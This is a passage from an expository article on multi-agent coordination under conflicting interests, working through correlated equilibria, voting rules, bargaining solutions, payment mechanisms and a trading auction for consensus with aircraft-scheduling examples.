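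A biased coin would work too. If it selects option 1 with probability w, agent 1's expected cost is 4 + 6w and agent 2's is 9 − 2w, and both still do best to obey. Agent 1 wants w to be 0 and agent 2 wants it to be 1, so they can now disagree about the odds. A coordinator who wants the lowest total cost would also set w to 0, so the signal would always select option 2 and no longer be random.

Private recommendations can achieve more than a public coin in some games. Lee and colleagues describe a three-player example of Aumann's in which each player earns 1 in equilibrium. If two of them secretly coordinate on one of two equally likely joint moves, the third does best to play safe, and all three earn 2. If the third player knew which move was coming, it could earn 3 at the others' expense, and the arrangement would no longer hold. Secrecy doesn't help in the running example, because both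 agents need to know which option to carry out.

#### Too many combinations

If n agents have m actions each, there are mⁿ joint actions, and the device needs a probability for every one of them. Seven agents with eight actions each have about 2.1 million. Im, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria*, propose a shortcut that rests on two facts. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies Aumann's inequality, and because the inequality is linear in the probabilities, so does every mixture of Nash equilibria. Their method has two steps:

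1. Compute a number of Nash equilibria, for example by starting a solver from different random points.
2. Choose the probability of using each one so as to minimise a measure of the group's cost, which can include fairness.

With a standard solver, finding one equilibrium among seven agents with eight actions each involves 63 linear equations, while computing a correlated equilibrium directly involves about 4.2 million. In the running example, the reduced method produces the coin, fair or biased.

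Im and colleagues tested the reduced method against the direct one on queues of aircraft competing for runways. Every five minutes, each queue either tries to use a runway or yields it. Yielding delays the aircraft in the queue, but two queues that try to use the same runway incur a much larger penalty. The direct method ran out of memory above 512 joint actions, while the reduced method handled all 2.1 million. Where both worked, the reduced method's average delay cost was at most 0.066% higher. The reduced method cut this cost by 1.8% to 50.4% compared with a single Nash equilibrium.

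The 0.066% figure comes only from the smaller problems. In larger ones, the solver found a shrinking share of all the equilibria, and the costs became less equal between queues.

Scale is hardly a problem for agents that already have a list of complete plans. If four aircraft each choose among 24 arrival orders, there are 331,776 joint choices, but only the 24 in which all four choose the same order are worth recommending. Scale matters more when the coordinator also has to work out which plans the agents would be willing to follow.

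#### Uncertain costs

To know whether agents will obey, the coordinator needs to know their costs. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, assume that the coordinator has only estimates. They require each agent to have no reason to disobey with at least a chosen probability α, the confidence level. If the error in the estimate for agent i follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵢ, the condition becomes

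(estimated expected gain from disobeying) + q(α) · σᵢ ≤ 0,

where q(α) is the number of standard deviations needed for that confidence, about 1.28 for 90%. The second term is a safety margin.

A safety margin can rule out options. Suppose σ is 8 for both agents in the running example and the coordinator wants 90% confidence, so the margin is 10.3. Under option 2, agent 1 would lose an estimated 16 by disobeying and agent 2 an estimated 11, both above the margin. Under option 1, agent 1 would lose only an estimated 10, so the coordinator can no longer recommend option 1 or use the fair coin. At 80% confidence the margin falls to 6.7, and both options are available again.

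In simulations with three queues of aircraft and two landing sites, Im and colleagues compared this method with one that treats the estimates as exact. At intermediate confidence levels, this method reduced agents' actual costs by 30–35%. At higher levels, agents disobeyed less often, but costs rose again because too few good recommendations remained.

#### An airport test

*Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) applies the method to aircraft waiting at their gates. In a virtual queue, a coordinator limits how many aircraft each airline may push back, and the airline decides which ones. Airlines typically choose the aircraft due to leave first. In the paper's simulation, the coordinator also recommended which aircraft to push back.

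When traffic slightly exceeded the runways' capacity for about an hour, the coordinator reduced accumulated delay cost by 6.0–8.9% compared with first come, first served. Savings were largest when the coordinator had exact figures for the airlines' costs. When the costs were very uncertain, the version without a safety margin sometimes did better than those with one, because it could use good plans that the margin ruled out.

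In a separate test with six airlines, that version led at least one airline to disobey in 10–20% of trials. With 90% confidence, the reduced method with a margin brought that rate close to zero.

A coordinator has four minutes to calculate each set of recommendations. Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, report that the direct method took longer than this once nine aircraft were waiting, while the reduced method stayed well within the limit for 14. Fourteen aircraft every four minutes is 210 possible pushbacks an hour, about twice the departure rate at Atlanta, one of the world's busiest airports. But their program found the equilibria by checking every combination of aircraft. Fourteen aircraft have 16,384 combinations, and each extra aircraft doubles the number, so much larger problems would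 need a different search method.

#### Who runs the device?

Two agents can produce a fair coin toss without an outsider. In a method Farrell and Rabin describe, both agents say "odd" or "even" at the same moment, then take one option if the words match and the other if they differ. An agent that picks its word at random makes the two options equally likely, whatever the other does. Over a network, each agent would have to commit to its word before seeing the other's.

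The loser might still demand another toss. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent has a reason to obey the signal only if it expects the others to obey the same one. The agents therefore need a convention about which toss counts and what it means. They also have to agree to use a toss at all, and agent 1 would prefer a rule that always selects option 2.

An airport already has a coordinator with some authority, and airlines may accept its recommendations because they keep the final decision. If the program finds no suitable equilibrium in time, the simulated airport uses first come, first served. However, Im and colleagues assume that airlines consider only their costs in the current four minutes. An airline that looked further ahead might reject a recommendation now to influence later ones.

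A fair coin uses no information about costs, so agents cannot influence it by misreporting them, but it selects the more expensive option half the time. A coordinator can do better only by estimating the costs, and if the estimates depend on the agents' reports, agent 2 again gains by exaggerating.

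## Can a vote, a bargain or a payment settle it fairly and truthfully?

A group can do better than a coin toss only by using what its members know about their own costs. In a vote, agents report only which options they prefer. Bargaining also accounts for how much each agent gains from agreeing, and payments require agents to back their claims with money.

### Votes

In the running example, agent 1 votes for option 2 and agent 2 votes for option 1. If a coin breaks the tie, the expected total cost is 15, compared with 13 for option 2. A third voter would prevent ties, but a majority can still choose the option with the higher total cost because votes don't measure how much each agent stands to gain or lose. Suppose a third agent has the same costs as agent 2. Option 1 wins by two votes to one at a total cost of 24, although option 2 would cost 22.

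#### Majority cycles

With three or more options, majority voting may produce no stable winner. Suppose three aircraft each want to arrive as early as possible and must choose among three arrival orders.

| | Arrives first | Second | Third |
|--|--|--|--|
| Order A | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 |
| Order B | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 | Aircraft 1 |
| Order C | Aircraft 3 | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 |

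Aircraft 2 and 3 prefer B to A, because B moves each of them up a place. For the same reason, aircraft 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and aircraft 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Whichever order the group adopts, two of the three would vote to move the first aircraft to the back.

The group could vote between two orders and then between the winner and the third. If everyone votes honestly, the order that enters last always wins, so the aircraft would now disagree about which order should enter last.

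Cycles cause a further problem when agents can fail. Wood, Mendes and Pulaj, in *Distributed Agreement in the Arrovian Framework*, study agents trying to agree on a common ranking of the options. If all the working agents prefer one option to another, the common ranking must too. Suppose one aircraft's computer may crash just after sending its ranking, so the others can't tell. If aircraft 2 has crashed, aircraft 1 and 3 remain, and both prefer C to B. If aircraft 3 has crashed, aircraft 1 and 2 remain, and both prefer A to C. To allow for both cases, aircraft 1 must settle on A, then C, then B, which is its own ranking. The same reasoning leaves the other two with their own rankings, so the three never agree.

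Wood and colleagues prove that cycles can make even weaker goals impossible, such as ending with only a few different rankings or with nearly identical ones. In this example, the group can avoid the problem by counting the ranking of an aircraft that has since crashed, if messages arrive on time.

#### False votes

Voters can gain by voting against their own preferences. Suppose the three aircraft vote between A and B, then between the winner and C. If all vote honestly, B beats A, C beats B, and aircraft 2 arrives last. But if aircraft 2 votes for A in the first round, A beats B and then C, and aircraft 2 arrives second.

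Changing the voting rule would not remove this temptation. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a result that Mark Satterthwaite also reached independently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that meets three conditions:

- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- At least three options can win.
- Chance plays no part.

Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by voting falsely.

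The theorem doesn't apply to the running example, which has only two options. A majority vote between two options is truthful, because voting for the one you like less can only help it win.

Truthful voting is also possible if preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose three people are choosing a meeting time, their ideal times are 9:00, 11:00 and 16:00, and each prefers times closer to their own ideal. If the rule picks the middle stated time, they meet at 11:00. The person who wants 16:00 can change the result only by naming a time before 11:00, which would move the meeting even further from 16:00. Arrival orders usually don't lie along a line like this.

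#### Minorities that keep losing

A vote settles the choice only if the losers accept the result. After a single vote they usually do best to accept it, because they would lose more by choosing differently from the winners.

An agent that loses every time has more reason to resist. Suppose two agents like agent 2 outvote agent 1 every day. Agent 1's daily costs are then 6 higher than they would be under option 2. Refusing for one day would add 10 to its costs. If the others responded by alternating between the options, agent 1 would save 3 a day on average and make up the extra 10 in four days.

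Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, point out that even a faction with 49% of the votes may have no influence under majority rule. They cite research on the role of majority voting in Sri Lanka's separatist war. Requiring consensus protects minorities, but it also lets anyone who likes the current situation block every change. If the group falls back on a majority vote after a deadline, the majority can wait for that vote.

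#### A lottery that rewards compromise

Drawing a ballot at random and adopting that voter's favourite gives every faction some influence. A faction with 20% of the voters gets its way 20% of the time, and nobody gains by lying. But voters have no reason to name a compromise, even if it is everyone's second choice.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, proposed a rule called Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC. It lets voters support a compromise on condition that enough others do:

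1. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means "I approve this option if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve it".
2. For each option, the rule finds the largest group of voters whose conditions can all hold together. Those voters count as approving the option.
3. The rule draws one ballot at random. Among the options that this voter approves, the one with the most approvals wins.

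Suppose 100 voters form factions of 55, 25 and 20. Each faction has its own favourite, worth 100 to its members and nothing to the others. A compromise is worth 80 to everyone. Under majority rule, the largest faction would get its favourite.

Under MaxParC, every voter can rate the compromise at 1, which means "I approve if everyone does". If they all do so, every condition is met and the compromise is certain to win. If the largest faction withdraws its support, everyone else's approval lapses too, and that faction's favourite wins only 55% of the time. This is worth an average of 55 to its members, who do better by supporting the compromise. Heitzig and colleagues prove that in cases like this, no faction or group of factions can gain by voting differently.

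A compromise that suits only some of the factions can still have a chance of winning the lottery. If an option is worth 80 to the factions of 55 and 25 but nothing to the third, it can win 80% of the time, and the third faction's favourite wins the other 20%.

The running example has no compromise option, so MaxParC amounts to a fair coin toss. If a third option cost agent 1 less than 7 and agent 2 less than 8, both would prefer it to the coin toss. It would win if both rated it above 0.

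Heitzig and colleagues tested the rule in nearly 3 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least-liked option to 100% for their favourite, satisfaction averaged about 67% under four common majority methods, 61% under MaxParC and 57% under the random ballot. However, in more than three-quarters of the decisions, the average voter's loss from switching from the best majority method to MaxParC was at most a seventh of the gap in satisfaction between the average and worst-off voters under that majority method. Chance still mattered under MaxParC, since one option was certain to win in only 19% of cases.

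They also ran an online experiment in which 616 people divided money in groups of five, with programs filling empty places in about half the rounds. Participants tried both MaxParC and plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, and earned about the same under each. When they could choose between the two, only 32% picked MaxParC, so it would have lost a majority vote on which rule to use. People who were usually in the majority were the most likely to prefer plurality voting.

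Heitzig and Simmons recommend such lotteries mainly for frequent, everyday decisions, where luck evens out. In their example, a couple would usually agree on a compromise and rarely need to toss a coin.

### Bargains

In a bargain, agents look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. In the running example, a mismatch costs each agent 20, so an agent's gain from an option is 20 minus that option's cost to the agent.

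| | Gain to agent 1 | Gain to agent 2 | Product | Smaller gain |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Option 1 | 10 | 13 | 130 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 16 | 11 | 176 | 11 |

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of gains. The egalitarian rule picks the one where the smaller of the two agents' gains is largest. Both choose option 2. The products of gains are the same as those for risk dominance, because an agent bears 20 whether it leaves an agreement or never reaches one.

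The two rules can disagree. Suppose option 2 gave gains of 30 and 5 instead. Its product would be 150, so the Nash rule would still select it, but the egalitarian rule would select option 1, because its smaller gain is 10 rather than 5. Moving from option 1 to option 2 would triple agent 1's gain and cut agent 2's by 62%. The Nash rule allows this because the product still rises, while the egalitarian rule depends only on the smaller gain. Each agent could therefore argue for the rule that favours it.

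The egalitarian rule also needs a common unit. If agent 1 measured its costs in a unit half as large, its original gains would become 20 and 32. The smaller gain would then be 13 for option 1 and 11 for option 2, so the egalitarian rule would switch to option 1. The Nash rule needs no common unit, for the same reason as risk dominance, so it would still choose option 2.

If the agents can also agree to toss a biased coin, the rules select different outcomes even with the original numbers. The table includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the utilitarian rule, which minimises total cost.

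| Rule | Chance of option 1 | Expected gains of agents 1 and 2 | Expected total cost |
|--|--|--|--|
| Nash | 0% | 16, 11 | 13 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 16, 11 | 13 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 29% | 14.3, 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Egalitarian | 62.5% | 12.25, 12.25 | 15.5 |

Making the expected gains equal costs the group 2.5 more than choosing option 2, and slightly more than tossing a fair coin.

#### Bargaining by concessions

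These rules describe an outcome, but agents also need a way to reach it. One procedure, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied for computer programs, is the monotonic concession protocol:

1. Both agents propose an option at the same time.
2. If either agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they adopt that proposal.
3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes by proposing something better for the other agent.
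4. If neither concedes, the talks fail.

The protocol does not say who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested that it should be the agent with more to lose, relative to what it is holding out for, if talks fail. For each agent, calculate

risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal.

An agent's risk is the highest probability of failure it would accept to hold out for its own proposal. The agent with the lower risk concedes.

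Suppose the running example has a third option that costs agent 1 5 and agent 2 8, so their gains are 15 and 12.

| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Agent 1's risk | Agent 2's risk | Who concedes |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | Option 2 | Option 1 | 6/16 = 38% | 2/13 = 15% | Agent 2 |
| 2 | Option 2 | Option 3 | 1/16 = 6% | 1/12 = 8% | Agent 1 |
| 3 | Option 3 | Option 3 | – | – | They agree |

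Option 3 also has the largest product of gains, 180. This is expected, because the agent with the lower risk is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product. Without option 3, agent 2 would concede in the first round and the two agents would agree on option 2.

But the agents need to know each other's gains to calculate the risks, and those gains depend on what a mismatch would cost. Suppose there are only two options and agent 2 claims that a mismatch would cost it 10, when it would really cost 20. Its gains then appear to be 3 and 1, and its risk rises to 67%. Agent 1 concedes, and they choose option 1. The Nash rule also wrongly selects option 1, because the products become 30 and 16. Such a claim is hard to check because the mismatch never happens.

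#### Two travellers choosing a joint route

In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) apply bargaining rules to two travellers who cross a network from different starting points to different destinations. Each wants to arrive as soon as possible. At some junctions they have a task to do, such as opening a gate, that takes less time if they do it together. Each traveller chooses a complete route in advance, including where to wait for the other.

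They prove that this game always has an equilibrium in which neither traveller randomises. If the travellers cooperate in equilibrium, they meet once, stay together for a while and then part for good. They must part where both want to leave, because if one would leave earlier, the other might plan to leave earlier still, and the cooperation could unravel.

For each place where the two travellers might part, at most one equilibrium needs considering, because it is at least as good for both of them as any other in which they part there. A program can therefore list the relevant equilibria quickly. Both travellers do at least as well in each of these as they would alone, but they may prefer different ones.

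Shedlezki and Agmon compared the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules on grid maps, measuring each traveller's gain against the time they would need alone. They also tried simpler conventions, such as minimising the longer of the two journeys. When there were several equilibria, all the methods gave each traveller nearly the same travel time, close to their time under the plan with the lowest total, so the choice of method mattered less than having one. When more than half the junctions rewarded cooperation, the worst equilibrium became much worse relative to the lowest-total plan.

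The choice of rule may matter more in other cases, such as the running example, where it changes the expected total cost by up to 2.5. The study doesn't test what happens when agents lie about their gains, because the travellers know each other's starting points and destinations.

Requiring an equilibrium can also make both travellers slower. In one example, the fastest shared path passes a junction where one traveller would leave early. To prevent this, they take a detour together, although both would arrive sooner if they could commit to the fastest path.

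### Payments

Payments can make exaggeration expensive. The Clarke mechanism, named after the economist Edward Clarke, is the basis of Ephrati and Rosenschein's proposal for computer programs. It has three steps:

1. Each agent reports its cost for every option.
2. A planner chooses the option with the lowest reported total.
3. Each agent pays for the harm its report does to the others. This is their total cost under the chosen option minus the lowest total they could have had without that agent.

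If the agents report honestly in the running example, option 2 wins. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have chosen option 1 at a cost of 7. Under option 2 it bears 9, so agent 1 pays the difference of 2. Agent 2 pays nothing, because agent 1 would have chosen option 2 anyway. Agent 1's cost, including the payment, is 6, which is less than the 10 it would bear under option 1.

Agent 2 no longer gains by reporting a cost of 14 for option 2. If it did, the planner would choose option 1, and agent 2 would pay 6 for raising agent 1's cost from 4 to 10. Agent 2's total cost would be 7 + 6 = 13 instead of 9.

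More generally, an agent's cost including its payment is

its own cost + the others' reported costs − an amount it cannot influence.

The agent therefore wants the planner to choose the option that minimises the agent's true cost plus the others' reported costs. Reporting honestly achieves this whatever the others report, so economists call honesty a dominant strategy.

The mechanism does not protect against groups of liars. Suppose again that two agents have agent 2's costs, so option 2 has the lower total. If both claim that option 2 would cost them 20 more than option 1, option 1 wins. Neither has to pay, because the other's claim alone would have defeated option 2.

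#### Where the money goes

Agent 1's payment of 2 has to leave the group. If it went to agent 2, agent 2 could gain by overstating its cost for option 2 as 12 instead of 9. The totals would be 17 and 16, so option 2 would still win, but agent 1 would pay 5 instead of 2, giving agent 2 an extra 3.

If the money does leave the group, the agents' costs are 6 and 9, for a total of 15. That is also the average total when a fair coin decides, so the agents as a group do no better than with the coin, even though the planner finds the better option. They would do better if they could keep the money without giving anyone a reason to lie.

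Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that, in general, no mechanism can guarantee efficiency, truthfulness and budget balance together (summarised in Kavner, 2026, *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*). Efficiency means choosing the option with the lowest total cost, truthfulness means that honesty is a dominant strategy, and budget balance means that payments within the group add up to zero.

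In the running example, an efficient and truthful mechanism must set each agent's payment to the other's reported cost for the chosen option, plus an amount that depends only on the other's report. The two payments therefore add up to the lowest total cost, plus one amount that depends only on agent 1's report and one that depends only on agent 2's. They can sum to zero for every pair of reports only if the lowest total cost is itself the sum of a part that depends only on agent 1's report and a part that depends only on agent 2's.

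The lowest total cost can't be written as a sum of separate parts, each depending on only one agent's report. Suppose agent 2 reports a cost of 7 for option 1 and raises its reported cost for option 2 from 9 to 14. If agent 1 reports costs of 10 for option 1 and 4 for option 2, the lowest total rises from 13 to 17. If agent 1 reports 4 for both options, the lowest total stays at 11. With separate parts, the change would be the same in both cases.

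#### Paying for expected harm

The expected-externality mechanism keeps the money in the group, but truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. Each agent pays for the harm its report would do on average, given what everyone believes about the others, instead of the harm it actually does.

Suppose everyone knows that agent 1 is equally likely to have 1 or 6 at stake, and agent 2 is equally likely to have 2 or 8. The agent that reports the larger stake gets its favourite option, and the agents pay each other as follows.

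| Report | When the agent gets its favourite | Payment to the other agent |
|--|--|--|
| Agent 1 reports 1 | Never | 0 |
| Agent 1 reports 6 | When agent 2's stake is 2 | ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Agent 2 reports 2 | When agent 1's stake is 1 | ½ × 1 = 0.5 |
| Agent 2 reports 8 | Always | ½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5 |

The true stakes in the running example are 6 and 2, so option 2 wins. Agent 1 pays 1 and receives 0.5, which makes the agents' costs 4.5 and 8.5. The total is 13, and no money leaves the group.

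An agent cannot increase what it receives by changing its own report, because that amount depends only on the other's report. If agent 2 exaggerated its stake of 2 and reported 8, it would pay 3.5 to guarantee a saving of 2. Honesty is each agent's best choice as long as it expects the other to be honest and accepts the stated probabilities.

An agent that learns more about another's stake can gain by misreporting its own. Suppose agent 2's stake is 8 and it hears that agent 1's stake is only 1. Agent 2 can report 2, still get option 1, and pay 0.5 instead of 3.5. If what it heard is wrong and agent 1's stake is 6, the group ends up with option 2, although option 1 has the lower total cost. The planner also has to know the probabilities before setting the payments, which is difficult if the agents have never met.

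#### Contracts that depend on the result

Kavner also gives up honesty as a dominant strategy, but does so by letting agents sign contracts before they vote. A contract promises a payment if a particular option wins. Under the consensus rule Kavner studies, an option wins only if everyone ranks it first; otherwise the group gets a default outcome.

In the running example, agent 1 could promise agent 2 a payment if option 2 wins. Any amount between 2 and 6 makes option 2 at least as good as option 1 for both. With a payment of 3, their costs would be 7 and 6. In one of Kavner's examples, a change benefits one of five agents by 8 and costs three others 2, 1 and 1. The agent that benefits pays the three those amounts, and all five can then vote for the change.

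Kavner proves that under this rule, agents can always find contracts that lead to an option with the lowest total cost and keep all payments within the group. No set of agents can then gain by changing its votes and contracts together. This addresses the kind of collusion that defeats the Clarke mechanism. However, the procedure for finding the contracts uses the agents' true preferences, and someone has to enforce the promises.

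The agents may also disagree about how much to pay. Kavner assumes agents will join any arrangement that leaves them no worse off, but notes that real agents might not. If one plan gives two agents 1 and 1,000 and another gives them 2 and 100, the agent that gets 1 might refuse to cooperate until the other accepts the second plan. In the running example, agent 2 could likewise hold out for a payment close to 6. Agents can settle the amount by trading, as in Im and colleagues' auction.

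#### Auctioning the right to play

Payments can help agents coordinate in another way, because what people are willing to pay reveals what they expect to happen. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) tested this in an experiment that Kim (1994), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Tacit Communication*, describes in detail. Nine players each chose an effort level e from 1 to 7. If the median choice was M, a player earned, in dollars,

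0.60 + 0.10M − 0.05(M − e)².

Players did best by matching the median, so any level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it. They earned $1.30 each if all chose 7 but only $0.70 if all chose 1. But choosing 7 was risky, because if the median was 4, a player earned $0.55 for choosing 7 and $1.00 for choosing 4. In groups without an auction, the median was never 7 in the first round, and it barely changed afterwards.

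In other sessions, 18 people bid for the nine places before each round. The price started at $0.65 and rose until only nine bidders remained. In the first rounds, places sold for between $0.95 and $1.24, and the median was below 7 in all but one case. Over later rounds, prices rose and the median climbed to 7. A player who paid more than $1.20 could make a profit only if the median was 7, so each player could tell from a high price that the others expected 7 too.

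Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *The Efficiency-Enhancing Effect of Auctioning the Right to Play*, found that standard equilibrium refinements don't explain this result. They attribute it to players being uncertain about one another and learning from earlier rounds.

The auction helped the players coordinate, but it did not make them richer. At prices above $1.20, they kept less than 10 cents of their $1.30. They also had no conflict to settle, because everyone preferred the same equilibrium.

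In principle, a price could also settle a conflict. Suppose that each agent in the running example can either pay a fee of 10.5 to take part or stay out at a cost of 20. Agent 1 gains 10 from option 1 and 16 from option 2, so it would pay only if it expected option 2. Agent 2 gains 13 from option 1 and 11 from option 2, so either gain would cover the fee. If agent 2 sees agent 1 pay, it can infer that agent 1 will choose option 2 and choose it too. But setting the fee requires knowing the agents' costs. The two fees also add up to 21, more than option 2's total cost of 13, and leave agent 2 only 0.5 better off than staying out.

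## How does the trading auction for consensus work, and what does it guarantee?

A payment from agent 1 can make option 2 acceptable to agent 2, but the agents must agree on the amount without knowing each other's costs. Im and colleagues' trading auction for consensus (TACo) settles the option and the payment together. Agents take turns naming the option they want, and each time they promise the others a small payment if the group adopts it. An agent that keeps naming the same option therefore makes it more expensive for itself and more attractive to the others.

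The agents pay in a secondary asset, such as money, tokens or carbon emission credits, which they may value differently. For example, an airline that is short of emission credits would give up more to keep one than an airline with plenty.

### The rules

The auction uses three tables, each with a row for every agent i and a column for every option j:

- The cost table C holds the intrinsic costs. Each agent knows only its own row.
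- The pay table P holds the units of the asset that each agent will owe if the group adopts each option.
- The offer table O holds the units that each agent will receive if the group adopts each option.

The pay and offer tables start at zero, and everyone can see them. Each agent also puts a private value bᵢ on one unit of the asset. Its profit from option j is

Jᵢⱼ = bᵢ(Oᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) − Cᵢⱼ.

Three further numbers are public: the trading unit d, a decrement factor γ between 0 and 1, and a tolerance ε. With n agents, the auction runs as follows:

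1. Agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent names the option that gives it the highest profit.
2. The agent's debt on that option grows by nd. Every agent's offer on the option, including the chooser's own, grows by d. The chooser ends up (n − 1)d units worse off on that option, and each of the others ends up d better off.
3. Everyone checks whether the balances O − P are the same as at an earlier point when the same agent was about to move. If so, the auction has entered a cycle and the same moves would repeat forever.
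4. If each agent's profits from the options in the cycle differ by less than ε, the auction ends. Otherwise the trading unit shrinks from d to γd, the agents clear their record of past balances, and the auction continues.
5. The group adopts the option that the most agents named on their latest turn. Agents then settle once, according to their balances on that option. Promises attached to the other options lapse.

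The auction needs no auctioneer, because every agent can update the public tables itself whenever it hears a choice. This suits aircraft, which can broadcast but not negotiate in pairs.

The other agents receive whatever one agent owes on an option, so the payments always add up to zero. The Green–Laffont result therefore implies that the auction cannot guarantee both truthfulness and the lowest total cost in every case.

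### The running example, step by step

Im and colleagues illustrate the auction with the four costs of the running example. Agent 1 values a unit of the asset at 0.8, agent 2 values it at 1.2, and the trading unit is 1. The table shows profits as costs because they are all negative. Each cost is the agent's intrinsic cost, plus the value of what it owes on that option or minus the value of what it is due. Balances list agent 1 first.

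| Step | Agent to move | Its cost for option 1 | Its cost for option 2 | It names | Balances on option 1 afterwards | Balances on option 2 afterwards |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | Option 2 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 7.8 | Option 1 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9.2 | 4.8 | Option 2 | +1, −1 | −2, +2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8.2 | 6.6 | Option 2 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 9.2 | 4.8 | Cycle found | | |

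At step 5, agent 1 faces the same costs as at step 3. Both agents have named only option 2 since then, so the options named in the cycle do not differ and the auction ends. Agent 1 pays agent 2 one unit. Agent 1's final cost is 4.8 and agent 2's is 7.8, compared with 4 and 9 for option 2 without a payment. The Gini index falls from 0.19 to 0.12.

Option 2 wins because agent 1 has more at stake, measured in units of the asset. Agent 1 has 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 units at stake, and agent 2 has 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7. Each time either agent insists on its favourite, both agents' preferences weaken by one unit. After three such moves, agent 2's preference has reversed and agent 1's has not. With two agents and two options, the agent with the smaller stake in units of the asset always gives way, unless the stakes are within one trading unit of each other.

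The size of the trading unit affects the payment. With a unit of 0.1 instead of 1, the auction takes 19 steps and agent 2 receives 0.8 units, for final costs of 4.64 for agent 1 and 8.04 for agent 2. As the unit shrinks, agent 2's compensation approaches half of the 2 it gives up, so its cost approaches 8, the same as it could expect from a fair coin toss. Agent 1's cost approaches 4.7, well below the 7 it could expect from the coin, so agent 1 gets nearly all the benefit of replacing the coin with an auction.

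With a large trading unit, the order of turns matters too. If agent 2 had gone first with d = 1, the auction would still have ended on option 2, but with no payment. Agent 2 would have been 1.2 worse off because it went first.

### Why the auction ends

Im and colleagues prove in three steps that the auction ends if every agent follows the rules.

**The auction always enters a cycle.** An agent loses (n − 1)d units on some option on its own turn, then gains d units on each of the other n − 1 agents' turns, so the sum of its profits over all options is the same every time its turn comes round. In the running example, agent 1's two costs add up to 14 at steps 1, 3 and 5, and agent 2's add up to 14.8 at steps 2 and 4.

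An agent always names an option at least as good as its average, so naming an option cannot push its profit far below that average. Because the sum is fixed, no profit can rise without limit. Profits move in steps of fixed size, so only finitely many positions are possible, and the auction must eventually return to one of them.

**In a cycle, each agent's profits are close together.** All the balances return to where they were, which can happen only if every agent has named each option in the cycle equally often. An agent that had named an option more often than the others would be deeper in debt on it. So each agent must have preferred each of these options at some point in the cycle, and its profits from them can differ by at most

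(m + 1)(n − 1)d·b_max,

where m is the number of options and b_max is the highest value any agent puts on a unit.

**Shrinking the trading unit narrows the difference.** The limit on the difference is proportional to the trading unit d, and every cycle that does not end the auction multiplies d by γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 reductions cut the limit to about a tenth of its original value. Eventually the limit falls below ε and the auction ends.

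#### How long it could take

Im and colleagues also give a limit on the number of steps:

⌈log_γ(ε / ((m + 1)(n − 1)d₀·b_max))⌉ × n × ((m + 1)(n − 1))^(nm),

where d₀ is the first trading unit. The first factor counts the reductions of the trading unit, and the rest limits the steps between them. For two agents and two options, the rest comes to 162. For four aircraft choosing among 24 arrival orders, it is 4 × 75⁹⁶, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰. In simulations of this case, the auction took a median of 53 steps and never more than 380. The limit is useless for planning, though the auction itself may be fast enough.

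The formula also leaves out the agents' stakes, so an auction can exceed its limit on steps. Suppose two agents want different options, each has 10,000 at stake and values a unit at 1, and the auction starts with d₀ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives a limit of 5,346 steps, but each step weakens the agents' preferences by only 1, so neither gives way for about 10,000 steps. The derivation counts the possible positions inside a cycle but omits the moves before the first cycle begins.

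The auction still ends after finitely many steps, but a correct limit on their number must depend on the agents' stakes, which are private. Agents could calculate this limit in advance only if they knew an upper bound on one another's costs.

### Simulations with four aircraft

Im and colleagues tested the auction on the waypoint problem, with four aircraft, 24 possible arrival orders and emission credits as the asset. They ran 1,000 trials, each with random urgency factors, expected arrival times and values for the credits. They compared the auction with majority voting, with adopting a randomly chosen aircraft's favourite order, and with two methods in which a coordinator imposed an order. The coordinator chose the order with the lowest total cost in the utilitarian method and the fairest order in the egalitarian method.

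The auction's optimality gap was 0% at both the median and the third quartile, so it matched the lowest total cost in at least three-quarters of the trials. The largest gap was 20.3%. Only the utilitarian method, whose gap is zero by definition, did better. That method needs a coordinator who knows every aircraft's costs and can enforce the result, while the auction needs neither to make the choice itself.

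The auction's median Gini index was 0.181, the lowest of the five methods. It was lower even than the egalitarian method's, because that method can only pick the fairest order on the list, while payments can make the costs of a given order more equal. The comparison favours the auction, since no other method included payments. A coordinator who imposed the cheapest order and made the winners compensate the losers might have done as well or better. When the orders differed little in cost, the auction's payments were relatively large and made some outcomes less equal by widening the differences between aircraft. Im and colleagues conclude that the trading unit should suit the size of the costs.

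#### Speed

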